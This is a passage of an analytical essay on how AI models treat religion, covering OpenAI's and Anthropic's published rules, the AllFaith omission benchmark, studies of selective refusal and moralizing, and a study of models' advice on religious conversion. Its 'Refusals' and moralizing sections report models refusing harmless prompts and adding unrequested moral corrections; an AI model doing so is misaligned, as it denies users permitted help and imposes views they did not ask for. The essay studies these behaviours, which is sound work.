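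A religious organisation that dislikes the defaults can set its own. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can explicitly replace a user-level default, so a diocese could offer an app that answers as a Catholic catechist would. ChatGPT itself is less flexible, because OpenAI wrote in 2025 that customising or localising its own products should never override anything above the level of a guideline, except to comply with the law. Mowshowitz reports that the principles containing this commitment didn't change in 2026. The description of objectivity as a stronger default implies that it sits above that level. If it does, ChatGPT should follow the same objectivity rule in Cairo as in Oslo unless the user asks for something else.

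### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's rules for Claude have changed more in character. The list of principles it published in 2023 for use in AI feedback drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Under one principle, the model was to pick the answer that discriminated least on grounds including religion. Under another, it was to pick the answer that most respected freedoms, including freedom of religion. Like the rule for InstructGPT's raters, these principles are meant to protect religion, but a model could follow both without ever explaining a religious argument.

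Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is a long essay explaining how Claude should behave and why. It applies to Anthropic's general models, and the company notes that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user had already coaxed an earlier text of this kind out of Claude Opus 4.5, and that Amanda Askell, the constitution's primary author, confirmed Anthropic had used that earlier text in training. The constitution is therefore a plausible cause of Claude's behaviour, which it would not be if it were only a public statement of principles.

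In the most relevant passage, Anthropic limits its honesty rules to sincere assertions, and gives the example that explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't imply endorsing it. The model can therefore give the kind of answer described as faithful in the mortgage example, explaining why jurists consider interest forbidden without adding that it has no view on the Quran's authority. Elsewhere Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge or civil servant who serves people across moral divides. It wants Claude to be able to argue for a position in terms its holders would recognise, and it lists as a fault lecturing or moralizing when nobody asked. It also warns against flattening the world's diversity, in a passage that explicitly mentions religions.

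An answer that replaced a Muslim jurist's reasons with generic ones about debt and stress would fail under these rules, because few Muslim jurists would recognise the argument as their own. The rules are less clear about what Claude should do when a user hasn't mentioned religion. Most people would be surprised if a civil servant volunteered what the Talmud teaches about parents. The comparison with a civil servant makes Claude explain religious views fairly, but it may also make Claude reluctant to bring them up.

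At least one cleric seems to have helped write the document. On a blog about copyright and AI, Currier lists a March 2026 Observer article headlined "The Catholic Priest Who Helped Write Anthropic's A.I. Ethics Code". This makes it harder to argue that no religious person was involved. As with raters, though, the faith of the people who wrote a rule matters less than what a model does after training on it.

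Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). It was a draft, and THE Journal reported that month, in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, that the company had not yet used it in training, so it can't explain how models already on the market treat religion.

### Whether the rules' near-silence explains anything

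*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the AllFaith benchmark, states that the Model Spec and Claude's constitution contain "almost no mentions of religion". The paper came out in May 2026 and cites a 2025 version of the Model Spec, so its description doesn't cover the October 2026 revision.

The claim looks fair as a count of mentions. The overview of OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, which sets out the company's aims and levels of authority, doesn't mention religion. Anthropic's constitution mentions it a few times in over 35,000 tokens by Willison's count, or very roughly 25,000 words. But counting mentions is a poor way to judge what a rule does, because a hundred mentions of religion in a list of protected groups might affect almost no answers. Anthropic's single example about religious teachings affects every answer in which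 Claude explains one.

Wingate and colleagues infer that the lack of religion in models' answers is "emergent", meaning that no rule requires it. They suggest that training incentives, safety policies and response habits might favour secular or therapeutic advice. Religion rarely appears in the published documents, which is evidence against a deliberate policy of leaving it out, though a company could keep such a policy in unpublished instructions. The published rules may still be partly responsible, because a rule can lead models to leave out religion without mentioning it.

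The similarity across companies is stronger evidence that no single document caused the pattern. Nearly all of the 27 models in the study rarely mentioned religion, and their American, Chinese and European developers don't share a set of rules. The companies may have written similar rules independently, trained on similar text, or learned from one another's models.

Comparing OpenAI's models before and after the October revision could show whether training on new rules changes how they treat religion, though Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. An easier experiment would give one model the same moral questions several times, with OpenAI's objectivity rule placed before the conversation, with no rule, and with an added sentence asking for religious reasons where many people would consider them relevant. This would show how the model interprets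 the wording, but training a model on a rule could have a different effect from placing it before the conversation.

### Refusals

Refusals are easier to detect than omissions, and their cause is clearer. Base models seldom refuse requests, so frequent refusals almost certainly come from tuning.

The best-known evidence on religion comes from models that are now several generations old. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models what emotions followers of different religions would feel in everyday situations. According to Wingate and colleagues' summary of the results for six religions, the models stereotyped Eastern religions and refused much more often for Judaism and Islam.

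Declining to guess how a Jewish person would feel about missing a train is defensible in itself, because Judaism doesn't determine the answer, but declining for Jews and Muslims while answering for Christians is not. Refusing to explain how a rabbi would rule on a ventilator would be much more serious, but a question about emotions doesn't test whether the same models would do that.

One plausible cause of these refusals is that models learned to react to particular words. In *XSTest* (2023), Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. The words "Jew" and "Muslim" appear often in the examples of hate speech that developers use to teach models what to refuse. If this is the explanation, the refusals have little to do with secular raters or with anyone's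 view of religious ethics. Similarly, if a developer's safety tests counted religious persuasion as a failure, a model trained to pass them might refuse to explain why missionaries believe what they preach.

In a later study, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) asked models for harmful content about various groups and found that the models refused more readily for some groups than for others, with differences by religion as well as gender, sexual orientation and nationality. Wingate and colleagues describe this *selective refusal* as a sibling of the omissions they study, but the two are only distantly related. A model that refuses to insult Muslims but agrees to insult Hindus treats Hindus unfairly, but it might still explain the ethics of both traditions equally well.

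Raters can also teach a model to refuse. In the 2022 paper that introduced constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers wrote that their earlier assistant often evaded sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasion. Training on written principles reduced this, but models trained for too long became harsh with users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy and accusatory answers, and judged that this helped. This is the most direct evidence that the wording of rules can both produce and reduce moralizing, although most of the prompts were attempts to provoke the model, not questions about what a church teaches.

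### Warnings and moral correction

Some warnings belong in an answer about religion. If a man with diabetes asks how to keep the Ramadan fast, the model should tell him that fasting can send his blood sugar dangerously low and that he should talk to his doctor first. Islamic law exempts people whose illness makes fasting dangerous, so an accurate account of the rule includes the medical warning. Adding that no religion should ask people to go hungry would be a moral correction he didn't request.

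A useful check is whether the model would give the same warning to a non-religious person in the same danger. A diabetic who fasts to lose weight should also hear about low blood sugar. A Jehovah's Witness who asks how to record her refusal of blood transfusions should learn that refusing blood can be fatal in some emergencies, because anyone who declines a potentially life-saving treatment should be told the risk. The model doesn't need to tell either of them that the decision is irrational.

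Questions about sex and gender are harder because people disagree about what counts as danger. Suppose a mother asks what the Catholic Church teaches about homosexuality. The model can answer that the Church considers homosexual acts sinful but not the inclination itself, and that it tells Catholics to treat gay people with respect. It might reasonably add that some Catholic theologians dissent, since leaving them out would make the tradition seem more uniform than it is. Telling her that love matters more than doctrine would be moralizing, even though many Catholics would agree. If she then writes that she plans to send her son to a programme that promises to change his orientation, the model should warn her, whether or not her reasons are religious, because researchers have linked such programmes to depression and suicide attempts and a specific person is now at risk.

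Similarly, when a wife asks what her church means by a husband's headship, the model should explain the teaching and how Christians disagree about it, without assuming that she is being abused. If she mentions that her husband hits her, her safety comes first.

Moralizing is harder to measure than refusal because whether a warning is useful or preachy depends on what the user asked and what was at stake. A count of warnings would include both kinds. It also would not show whether religion or conservative conclusions triggered the warnings, since the two often appear in the same request.

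### A matched test for moralizing

A researcher could separate religion from conservatism by asking a model to explain four arguments about assisted dying:

| | Religious reasons | Secular reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Against legalising it | The Catholic argument that life is a gift from God | The disability-rights argument that legal change puts pressure on disabled people |
| For legalising it | The theologian Hans Küng's argument that God gives people responsibility for their own dying | The argument from personal autonomy |

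The requests should be worded identically except for the argument they name. Readers would classify every sentence that went beyond the request as a fact about danger, a note that others disagree, or a moral correction. The readers should come from several religions and none, because people tend to notice preaching more when they disagree with it. Using only an LLM judge would be risky, since it might have the same tendency the study is testing for.

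Suppose, as an invented example, that the model adds a moral correction to 30% of its accounts of the Catholic argument, 28% of the disability-rights accounts, 5% of the accounts of Küng and 4% of the autonomy accounts. The corrections would then depend on the argument's conclusion and very little on whether its reasons are religious. If the figures were 30%, 8%, 27% and 5%, the corrections would depend mainly on whether the reasons are religious. A study that used only the Catholic argument and the argument from autonomy would find a large gap in both cases, so its results couldn't be used to determine whether the conclusion or the religious reasons caused the gap.

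Detecting a small difference would take many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%, a researcher would need about 680 independent answers of each kind, according to a standard calculation. Repeated answers to one question aren't independent, so the researcher would need many topics, such as contraception, modest dress and the roles of husbands and wives, and arguments from several religions.

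Half of the requests could also mention a person in danger, such as a grandmother whose family is pressing her to decide quickly. A well-behaved model would warn about the pressure in those versions, at similar rates for religious and secular arguments, and omit the warning from the others. A model that warned just as often when nobody was at risk would be warning out of habit. If it did so mainly for religious arguments, it would be treating religion itself as dangerous.

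## How often models leave religion out of moral advice

Omissions are harder to identify in a model's answer than refusals or sermons, because counting them requires a standard for what the answer should have contained. Wingate and colleagues based their standard on a survey of what Americans expect, and used it to build the AllFaith Religious Representation Benchmark. The benchmark is meant to detect what they call *omissive bias*, a systematic failure to bring up a perspective that is relevant to the question. The idea that absence can do harm comes partly from media research in the 1970s, when George Gerbner and Larry Gross argued that groups missing from television come to seem unimportant.

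### How the benchmark works

Most of the questions come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. A program extracted roughly 1.2 million candidate questions. A Qwen model cut these to about 4,500, GPT-5 cut those to about 1,100, and the researchers chose 205 by hand. They added 138 questions from Latter-day Saint materials, a Jewish non-profit, and researchers at a Baptist university and a Catholic university. The questions are not directly about religion. Typical ones are "How do I recover from the worst heartbreak?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?"

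The researchers told both filtering models to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. Fewer than 0.4% of the candidates passed the first filter, so the results don't describe moral questions in general. The filtering also suggests that a model can, when asked, identify questions to which religion is relevant, even if it would leave religion out of its own answer.

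The researchers kept 150 of the 343 questions for the benchmark and asked each question once to 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They left the system prompt blank, so the models had no standing instructions or information about the user. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer from 0 to 4, and the researchers counted every score above 0 as a mention of religion.

An answer got full marks if it named a religion, a religious practice or a religious leader anywhere. In slides by the consortium behind the study, CEFE-AI (2026), a long answer about happiness got full marks for mentioning Buddhism in a sentence that also lists Stoicism. Even by this lenient standard, the average score was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 scored clearly higher.

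One run of 150 questions gives each model's score a margin of error of four or five percentage points, so small differences in rank mean little. Chance can't plausibly explain the low average across all 27 models. That average also fits the secular-rational lean that Zhang and colleagues found across 21 models.

The survey firm Verasight recruited 1,125 American adults, who each rated ten of the 343 questions, giving about 33 ratings per question. Participants rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The ratings averaged about 3 ("maybe"). More religious participants gave higher ratings, but non-religious participants still gave moderate ones. In its press release, Brigham Young University (BYU), which leads the consortium, reported this as a finding that "most people expect religious perspectives".

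To compare people with the models, Wingate and colleagues also converted people's ratings to yes or no. They don't give the cutoff, so the 59% of people counted as having "expected" religion may include some who answered "maybe".

### An answer about a year of mistakes

In one benchmark question, a user worries that she made "a lot of mistakes in the past year" and asks what to do. GPT-5.4 told her to list the mistakes and sort them into those she can fix, those that call for an apology, and those nobody can change. It explained what a good apology contains, suggested a short rulebook for the coming year, and warned her not to conclude that she is a failure. Wingate and colleagues object that the answer leaves out confession, repentance and absolution, which religious traditions developed for this situation. After the conversion to yes or no, people's expectation of religion for this question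 was 0.63, while the models averaged 0.04, meaning that one of the 27 mentioned it.

The answer ends by suggesting that a user with overwhelming shame might talk to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The judge's instructions assign a score of 1 to a passing mention of religion in a list of options. The judge gave this answer 0, although a spiritual advisor is arguably a religious leader. One doubtful score barely affects an average over 4,050 answers, but the researchers picked this answer as representative, and they report no check of the judge's scores against human readers. If the judge often missed phrases like this one, models mention religion more than 8.4% of the time.

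A count of mentions also can't measure how well an answer would serve a believer. The *Flourishing AI Insights Report*, from the faith-technology company Gloo, compares models' scores on a general standard of good advice and on a Christian one. The frontier models scored between 10 and 22 points lower on the Christian standard, which isn't surprising because it requires something the user didn't ask for. Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 dropped the most, although a later Grok model mentioned religion most often in the AllFaith test.

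### How the design widens the gap

The 150 questions are those on which the models' answers differed most from people's expectations. This is a reasonable way to test for improvement, since questions that models already handle well would add little. But it means the 0.084 average covers only the worst 44% of a list that the researchers had already filtered for religious relevance. They give no average for all 343 questions. In a hypothetical case where models mentioned religion in 30% of their answers to the 193 discarded questions, the average for the full list would be about 21%.

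Selecting questions by the size of the gap also inflates the measured share of people who expect religion in the answer. With only about 33 ratings per question, some questions will by chance have drawn unusually religious raters, and those questions are more likely to be selected. If exactly half of Americans expected religion in the answer to every question, and the models treated all the questions alike, the 150 questions with the highest ratings would still show about 58% expecting it. The researchers could have avoided this by using half of the ratings to choose the questions and the other half to measure expectations.

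The clearest result for the full list of 343 questions is a correlation of 0.257 between people's ratings of the questions and the models'. Wingate and colleagues describe the two as largely uncorrelated. The correlation is weak, but with this many questions it is very unlikely to be chance, so models do mention religion somewhat more often where people expect it. The true correlation is probably stronger, because averages of 33 ratings are noisy and noise lowers a correlation. The filters also removed questions for which nobody would expect religion, such as how to descale a kettle. Models presumably leave religion out of those too, so including them would probably have raised the correlation.

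The selection may also explain a contradiction in the paper. In the abstract and discussion, the researchers write that models mention religion more readily for abstract questions about death and meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage. In the results, they report higher scores for grief and happiness and lower ones for ethics and purpose. The figures that Axios and Deseret News (2026) published fit the results section:

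| Topic | People who expected religion | Model answers that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Existential or metaphysical questions | 53% | 3% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

The figures for existential questions come from Deseret News. Axios gives 5% as the lowest rate for any topic, so the two outlets may have used different versions of the results. The grief figures are based on only ten questions.

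The discussion uses topic names, such as "Death, Fate & the Human Condition", that don't match the nine themes of the final 150 questions. Those names may belong to the full list, in which case both accounts could be right. If models mention religion in most answers about death but hardly any about human nature, the gap for death would be small. Most questions about death would then be removed, leaving existential questions where models leave religion out. This is a guess, since the discussion cites charts of the 150 questions and at least one question about death ("What happens after we die?") is among them. Either way, the benchmark's published figures don't support the widely repeated claim that models treat religion as philosophy and leave it out of practical matters.

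The survey's wording is another problem. Participants read that they would see "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between "two ordinary people". The instructions prompted them to think about religion and didn't mention AI. Friends usually know whether the other person goes to church, while the models in this test had no information about the user. The word "expect" is also ambiguous. An atheist in Alabama may expect her neighbours to mention God when she asks about grief, and wish they wouldn't. This would explain why non-religious participants gave moderate ratings.

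People may expect religion in an answer even when the question isn't a moral one, as with the benchmark's question "How old is the universe?" Their expectation of religion in the answer was 0.65, slightly higher than for the question about mistakes. GPT-5.4 gave the well-established answer, 13.8 billion years, and the researchers marked it down for not acknowledging creation narratives. They had instructed the model filtering WildChat questions to discard anything mainly factual, so including this question seems to break their own rule. Participants may simply have expected the topic to start an argument about Genesis.

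None of these problems is likely to reverse the main finding that models rarely mentioned religion in answers to questions where many people, and at least two other models, judged it relevant. The size of the gap is much less certain. A better survey would give people a question they might really ask an AI system and ask what they want from its answer.

### Who made the benchmark

Sixteen people wrote the paper. Ten are at Brigham Young University, which The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints owns, and the others are at Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic), Yeshiva (Jewish) and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, a Latter-day Saint non-profit. The foundation and the Simmons Research Endowment supported the study, and the foundation's executive director, Josh Coates, co-wrote the paper. The idea for the consortium came from the Church, according to Sinai and Synapses, a group that works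 on religion and science.

These interests are a reason to look closely at choices that widened the gap and at whose concerns the questions reflect, but they don't make the results wrong, and anyone can rescore the published questions. Of the final 150 questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, more than from all the other religious contributors together, and none came from a Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist organisation. The researchers kept 53% of the WildChat questions but only 30% of those from religious sources, so the large gaps came disproportionately from what ordinary users had asked.

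In its slides, CEFE-AI describes its work as "not a proselytizing effort", and the paper takes no position on which values models should hold. The slides also list things that AI could do about religion. Some, such as representing religion fairly to non-religious people, would suit almost any user. Another is to "amplify the good in religion", which would favor religion unless the model did the same for unbelief.

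The study also can't show why models omit religion, because the researchers tested only finished models. David Wingate, the lead author, told Sinai and Synapses that Chinese and open-weight models behaved a little more like Grok. He suspects the companies' tuning makes the difference, but said nobody outside the companies can check. At the time of the interview, he had not rerun the test on newer models.

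### Whether silence is neutral

Wingate and colleagues write that secularism "is not necessarily neutrality". If a model tells a grieving man to see a therapist, call a friend and read a book, its answer conveys a view about who can help, even though it never mentions God. The answer is neutral between Catholicism and Islam but not between religious and secular ways of coping.

Kadous, Olsen and colleagues (2026) tried to spell out this view in *FaithfulBench*, which tests whether models' advice upholds the user's faith. They read a sample of the low-scoring answers and identified eight recurring assumptions, including that the user's own choice comes before everything else, that guilt is a symptom to relieve, and that a vow is open to renegotiation. They accept that each can be good practice in secular counselling, but they object that together the assumptions make up a moral tradition of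 their own, which models present as neutral. The list is their own reading of the transcripts, and they haven't tested it formally, but it is more useful than a general complaint about secularism because other researchers could count how often each assumption appears.

A blogger at Roll to Disbelieve gives the secular reply that "reality-based advice tends to be secular in nature". This is a strong objection to a model that promises prayer will cure depression, but a weaker one to a model that mentions a hospital chaplain or describes what Jewish mourners do in the first week after a funeral. This information is factual, and a user can find it helpful without believing in God.

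Leaving religion out of moral advice isn't neutral, but that alone doesn't make it a fault. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that every answer leaves something out, and Stoics and Marxists could also complain that models ignore them. The main argument for including religion is that about three-quarters of humanity belongs to one. Fauria (2026) reports in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reasoned similarly, saying that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. But the number of religious people worldwide doesn't settle what a model should tell a particular person. If it did, a model should tell a Czech atheist about prayer because Nigerians and Brazilians pray.

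There is also no evidence yet that mentioning religion improves advice, as The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) points out. A trial could test this by giving people with real problems answers with or without a religious paragraph, then asking them a month later what they did and whether the advice helped.

### Rules for citizens and officials

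Political philosophers have argued for decades about when people should keep religious reasons to themselves. The best-known case for restraint is John Rawls's idea of *public reason*. Citizens of a democracy disagree deeply about God and the good life, yet they use the law to coerce one another. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that citizens deciding constitutional questions and matters of basic justice should therefore rely on reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), he allowed people to bring religious reasons into political debate at any time, provided they also offer sufficient political reasons in due course.

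Rawls's idea of public reason gives little support to a secular default in moral advice. He applied it to judges, officials, candidates for office, and citizens deciding fundamental political questions. A woman choosing a care home for her father, by contrast, is not using state power against anyone. Rawls also exempted what he called the background culture, which includes churches, universities and clubs, and denied that political principles apply directly to the internal life of families.

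Rawls also distinguished public reason from secular reason. He thought a philosophy that makes personal autonomy the highest good was as unsuitable a basis for law as Catholic theology. If his rule did cover private advice, it would exclude both a model's advice to put personal growth first and an appeal to the commandment to honour one's parents. He also described a practice he called reasoning from conjecture, which is close to giving a faithful account of a view without endorsing it. A person argues from someone else's beliefs, without holding them, to show that those beliefs allow a political conclusion. Rawls required only that she do this sincerely and without manipulation.

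In "Religion in the Public Sphere" (2006), Jürgen Habermas argued that only secular reasons should count inside parliaments, courts and government offices, so someone has to translate religious reasons into generally accessible language first. Elsewhere, believers may give religious reasons without translating them. Habermas wanted secular citizens to help with the translation and to stay open to the possibility that religious language contains truths they lack.

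In his 2001 speech "Faith and Knowledge", he also warned that translation can lose something. When people replaced the idea of sin with guilt, he said, they kept the wish for forgiveness but had no answer to the harder wish to undo the suffering they had caused. GPT-5.4's answer about mistakes illustrates this. Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish jurist, taught that a repentant person must stop the wrong, regret it, resolve not to repeat it and confess it to God. If she has wronged another person, she must also make amends and ask for forgiveness. The model's advice covers much of this without God. They differ on what nobody can change. The model recommends learning from the mistake, while Maimonides says that someone who has wronged a person who then died should take ten people to the grave and confess there.

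The rite at the grave also shows what a summary of religious principles can miss. Fauria reports the anthropologist Webb Keane's concern that AI companies treat religion as a set of moral principles they can extract, which distorts faiths whose followers don't see them primarily that way. A model could accurately state the principle "take responsibility for your mistakes" without mentioning the rite.

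Nicholas Wolterstorff rejected the demand for restraint even in politics. In *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a debate with Robert Audi, he pointed out that many believers think they are obliged to base their decisions about justice on their religion, so a rule requiring them to find other reasons conflicts with how they practise their faith. He added that respecting a Jewish citizen means respecting her both as a free and equal person and as someone who holds that particular faith.

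Wolterstorff also distinguished two kinds of state neutrality, keeping a distance from all religions and treating religious and secular outlooks alike, and he preferred the second. A model that always suggests a therapist and never a rabbi is neutral only in the first way. The second is harder in practice. The same consortium's study of religious conversion found that models favour some religions over others, so a model that raised religion more often might also spread that favouritism.

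Most private advice falls outside this debate. Rawls asked for restraint because a law binds people who reject the reasons for it, whereas a user can ignore a model's advice. His argument applies when a government puts a model in a benefits office or a state school, because the model then acts for the state. The case is harder when a voter asks how her faith bears on a referendum about assisted dying, but any duty of restraint would still be hers and not her adviser's. A model that withheld Catholic arguments from a Catholic voter would impose Rawls's position on someone who may agree with Wolterstorff.

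A company that advises hundreds of millions of people has influence that a friend lacks. Wingate worries that if models never raise religion, it will gradually disappear from online discussion. Others worry that models that do raise it will end up proselytizing. Nobody has measured either effect, but the size of the audience is a reason to be careful about both.

Doctors and counsellors are a closer comparison than legislators, because they give personal advice to strangers whose beliefs they don't know. Some doctors take a brief "spiritual history", asking whether faith matters to the patient and whether it should play a part in her care. This way they raise the subject themselves without recommending prayer to everyone.

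### Advice that fits the user

DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate for Sinai and Synapses, gave an argument for leaving religion out that AI companies might accept. A model can't give every religion's view of every problem, and choosing one would be unfair, so it is safer not to mention religion until the user names theirs. This also protects people whom a mention of religion could hurt. For example, someone who left an abusive church and asks how to stop feeling guilty may not want to hear about pastors.

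This policy is weak because it depends on users knowing that they have to ask. Kadous and colleagues, including Kalman, measured how models' advice changes when the prompt states the user's faith. They wrote 555 dilemmas from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy, and gave them to five models. In one condition the prompt didn't mention the user's faith, and in another a line said that the user was, for example, a practising Catholic who wanted to live by their faith. After each answer, the user pushed back once. Two LLM judges then scored the advice from −1, against the user's tradition, to +1, in line with it.

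With one extra sentence from the user, the average rose from −0.03 to +0.40 for Catholics and Sunni Muslims, and from +0.10 to +0.55 for Protestants, Jews and Eastern Christians. The models could therefore give much more faithful advice than they did by default.

The low scores without that sentence are harder to interpret as a fault. The judges compared each answer with the teaching of a religion that the user hadn't named, and advice that suits a devout Catholic could be wrong for a Methodist with the same problem. Some dilemmas did contain clues to the user's religion. In one, a new employee's weekly meeting clashed with Friday congregational prayer, and he had already decided to pray alone at his desk. The model Inkling correctly explained that the congregational prayer is a distinct obligation, then told him that "only you can decide" whether missing it was acceptable. Both judges marked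 this answer down, even though it addressed his religion. Whether they were right depends on whether a model should press a believer to follow his religion's rules or only make sure that he knows them.

Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that he would have been happy with one sentence at the end of an answer saying that there are also religious perspectives on the question and offering to explore them. That would suit the woman with the care-home question well, because it is quick to read, favours no religion, and lets her decide whether to hear more. It would be less suitable for someone in a crisis, who needs a phone number for help more than a choice of perspectives.

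If a man mentions that he is fasting for Ramadan and asks whether to lend money to his brother, the model has a strong reason to include what Islam teaches about loans. When a question has no such clue, reasonable people can disagree about whether a model should offer a religious perspective, and leaving it out is, by itself, weak evidence of bias. A model is not at fault for leaving religion out of an answer about the age of the universe.

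The AllFaith benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because every mention of religion earns full marks. A company could get a perfect score by adding Wingate's sentence to every answer. Wingate and colleagues write that their aim is religion in the right places, not more of it everywhere. A test of that aim would ask each question in several versions, in which the user mentions a mosque, says she is an atheist, or gives no clue about her beliefs. It would also include questions where religion has no bearing, and deduct marks for raising it there. Adding the same sentence to every answer would then gain marks with the user who mentions a mosque, but lose them with the atheist and on the questions where religion has no bearing.

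## Whether models favour some religions over others

A model might leave religion out of its advice because training taught it to prefer unbelief, or only because the user hadn't mentioned religion. One way to tell is to have the user mention both religion and unbelief and see which the model encourages. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), who belong to the consortium behind the AllFaith benchmark, did this in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* by asking 20 models about changing religion. On average, the models favoured some religions over others but did not favour atheism.

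### How the conversion study works

The researchers chose 14 identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shiite, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Baha'i, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. In each message, a user said they had held one identity all their life but felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. There are 14 × 13 = 182 such moves, counting each direction separately, so the 20 models wrote 3,640 answers.

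GPT-5.4 then rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). A model's *joining score* for a religion is the average rating of its 13 answers to people who want to join. Its *leaving score* is the average for the 13 who want to leave. The difference shows whether the model favours the religion:

> preference = joining score − leaving score

For example, when a Buddhist felt drawn to Catholicism, Grok 4.20 wrote that listening to the feeling was brave and that a lasting pull "may be what Christians call grace". When a Catholic felt drawn to Buddhism, it recommended going deeper into Catholic contemplative prayer and warned against "spiritual tourism". The judge scored the first answer 7 and the second 2. If Grok's other answers about Catholicism had all been neutral 4s, its joining score would be (7 + 12 × 4)/13 = 4.23 and its leaving score (2 + 12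 × 4)/13 = 3.85, a preference of +0.38.

Every answer counts once towards joining one religion and once towards leaving another, so a model's 14 preferences always add up to zero. If a model objected only to Jehovah's Witnesses, it might give a 1 to everyone who wanted to become a Witness, a 7 to everyone who wanted to stop being one, and a 4 to everyone else. It would then seem to favour each of the other 13 identities slightly, with a preference of +0.46. A small positive preference for one religion may therefore reflect the model's view of another religion more than its view of that one.

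Six people checked the judge by rating 28 of the answers. They agreed closely with one another, and 88% of the judge's ratings fell within a point of theirs. But the six came from the research group, and neither they nor the judge were blind to the study's focus on bias. With only 28 answers spread over 14 identities, the check was also too small to show whether the judge, GPT-5.4, rates answers about a particular religion too generously. The judge rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers about 0.8 points higher than people did. One of these answers told a Hindu that the Baha'i faith would "expand upon the spiritual truths" they already knew. People rated it 5.7, and the judge rated it 7.

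The wording of the question seems to matter less. In a smaller test with three models and four identities, the researchers changed "feeling drawn" to "have decided", made the old religion less central to the user's life, or added that the user's family would be supportive. The scores changed, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions.

### Which religions the models favoured

Averaged over all 20 models, the most favoured identities were Catholic, Baha'i and Sikh, and the least favoured were Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. The joining and leaving scores show that these preferences have different sources:

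| Identity | When a user wants to join | When a user wants to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Catholic | Nearly all models encourage it | Models are neutral on average |
| Atheist, agnostic | Models encourage it | Models encourage it more |
| Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist | About the same as for leaving | About the same as for joining |
| Jehovah's Witness | Models discourage it | Models encourage it |

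All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses. On nine of the other identities, the models disagreed too much for the researchers to report a common direction, so the average is a poor guide to what a user of any one model will read. Buddhism has a neutral average only because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two other models strongly disfavoured it. The Baha'i faith ranks near the top on average, but Religion News Service's *AI has a bias toward Catholicism, researchers say* (2026) lists both Grok and Anthropic's models as negative towards it.

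### Agnosticism in the headlines

Press reports of the study gave opposite impressions of how models treated agnosticism. Christianity Daily reported that agnosticism received the highest endorsement, at 70%, ahead of the Baha'i faith at 63% and Catholicism at 61%, while Axios listed it among the identities that models were biased against.

Both results can be true because the 70% covers only answers to users who wanted to become agnostic. Models encouraged agnostics who wanted to become something else even more, so the difference between joining and leaving is negative. Models seem to encourage both adopting and leaving agnosticism, which is different from promoting it. Only 32% of answers encouraged joining Sunni Islam, but its joining and leaving scores were close, so models presumably didn't often encourage leaving it either. Christianity Daily's figures cover 14 models and the paper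 covers 20, so the two sets of results may not match exactly.

The pattern for atheism is similar. The odds that a model supported joining atheism were 17% lower than for Catholicism, and the odds that it supported leaving were 103% higher. For example, DeepSeek Chat v3.1 told an atheist drawn to Sikhism that the journey was "a move toward meaning, community, and ethical living", implying that the atheist's life had lacked all three. Llama 4 Maverick suggested that a Catholic drawn to agnosticism explore their doubts through prayer and scripture.

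These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that secular raters or companies taught models to dislike religion. Models may still have a secular default, because a model can omit religion from advice without preferring atheism. Users didn't mention religion in the AllFaith test, but they did in the conversion study, where most models tended to support whatever change the user proposed. If models usually follow the user's lead, that would explain why they left religion out in the first study and encouraged the user's choice in the second, but not why they encourage some changes more than others.

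The results for individual models also count against the idea that a single pro-religious or anti-religious attitude explains their behaviour. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more often than any other model in the AllFaith test, yet in the conversion study it favoured becoming an atheist or agnostic over ceasing to be one. OpenAI's models rarely mentioned religion, but Religion News Service reports that they leaned against both atheism and agnosticism. If hostility to religion caused the omissions, one would expect the models that mentioned religion less to be more favourable to atheism and agnosticism.

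### When a warning is fair

Israelsen and colleagues do not call every difference a bias, since religions differ in what they demand and in how readily they accept converts. A model that warns a prospective Jehovah's Witness about shunning gives accurate information that anyone thinking of joining would want. Congregations do cut off some former members, and relatives often join in.

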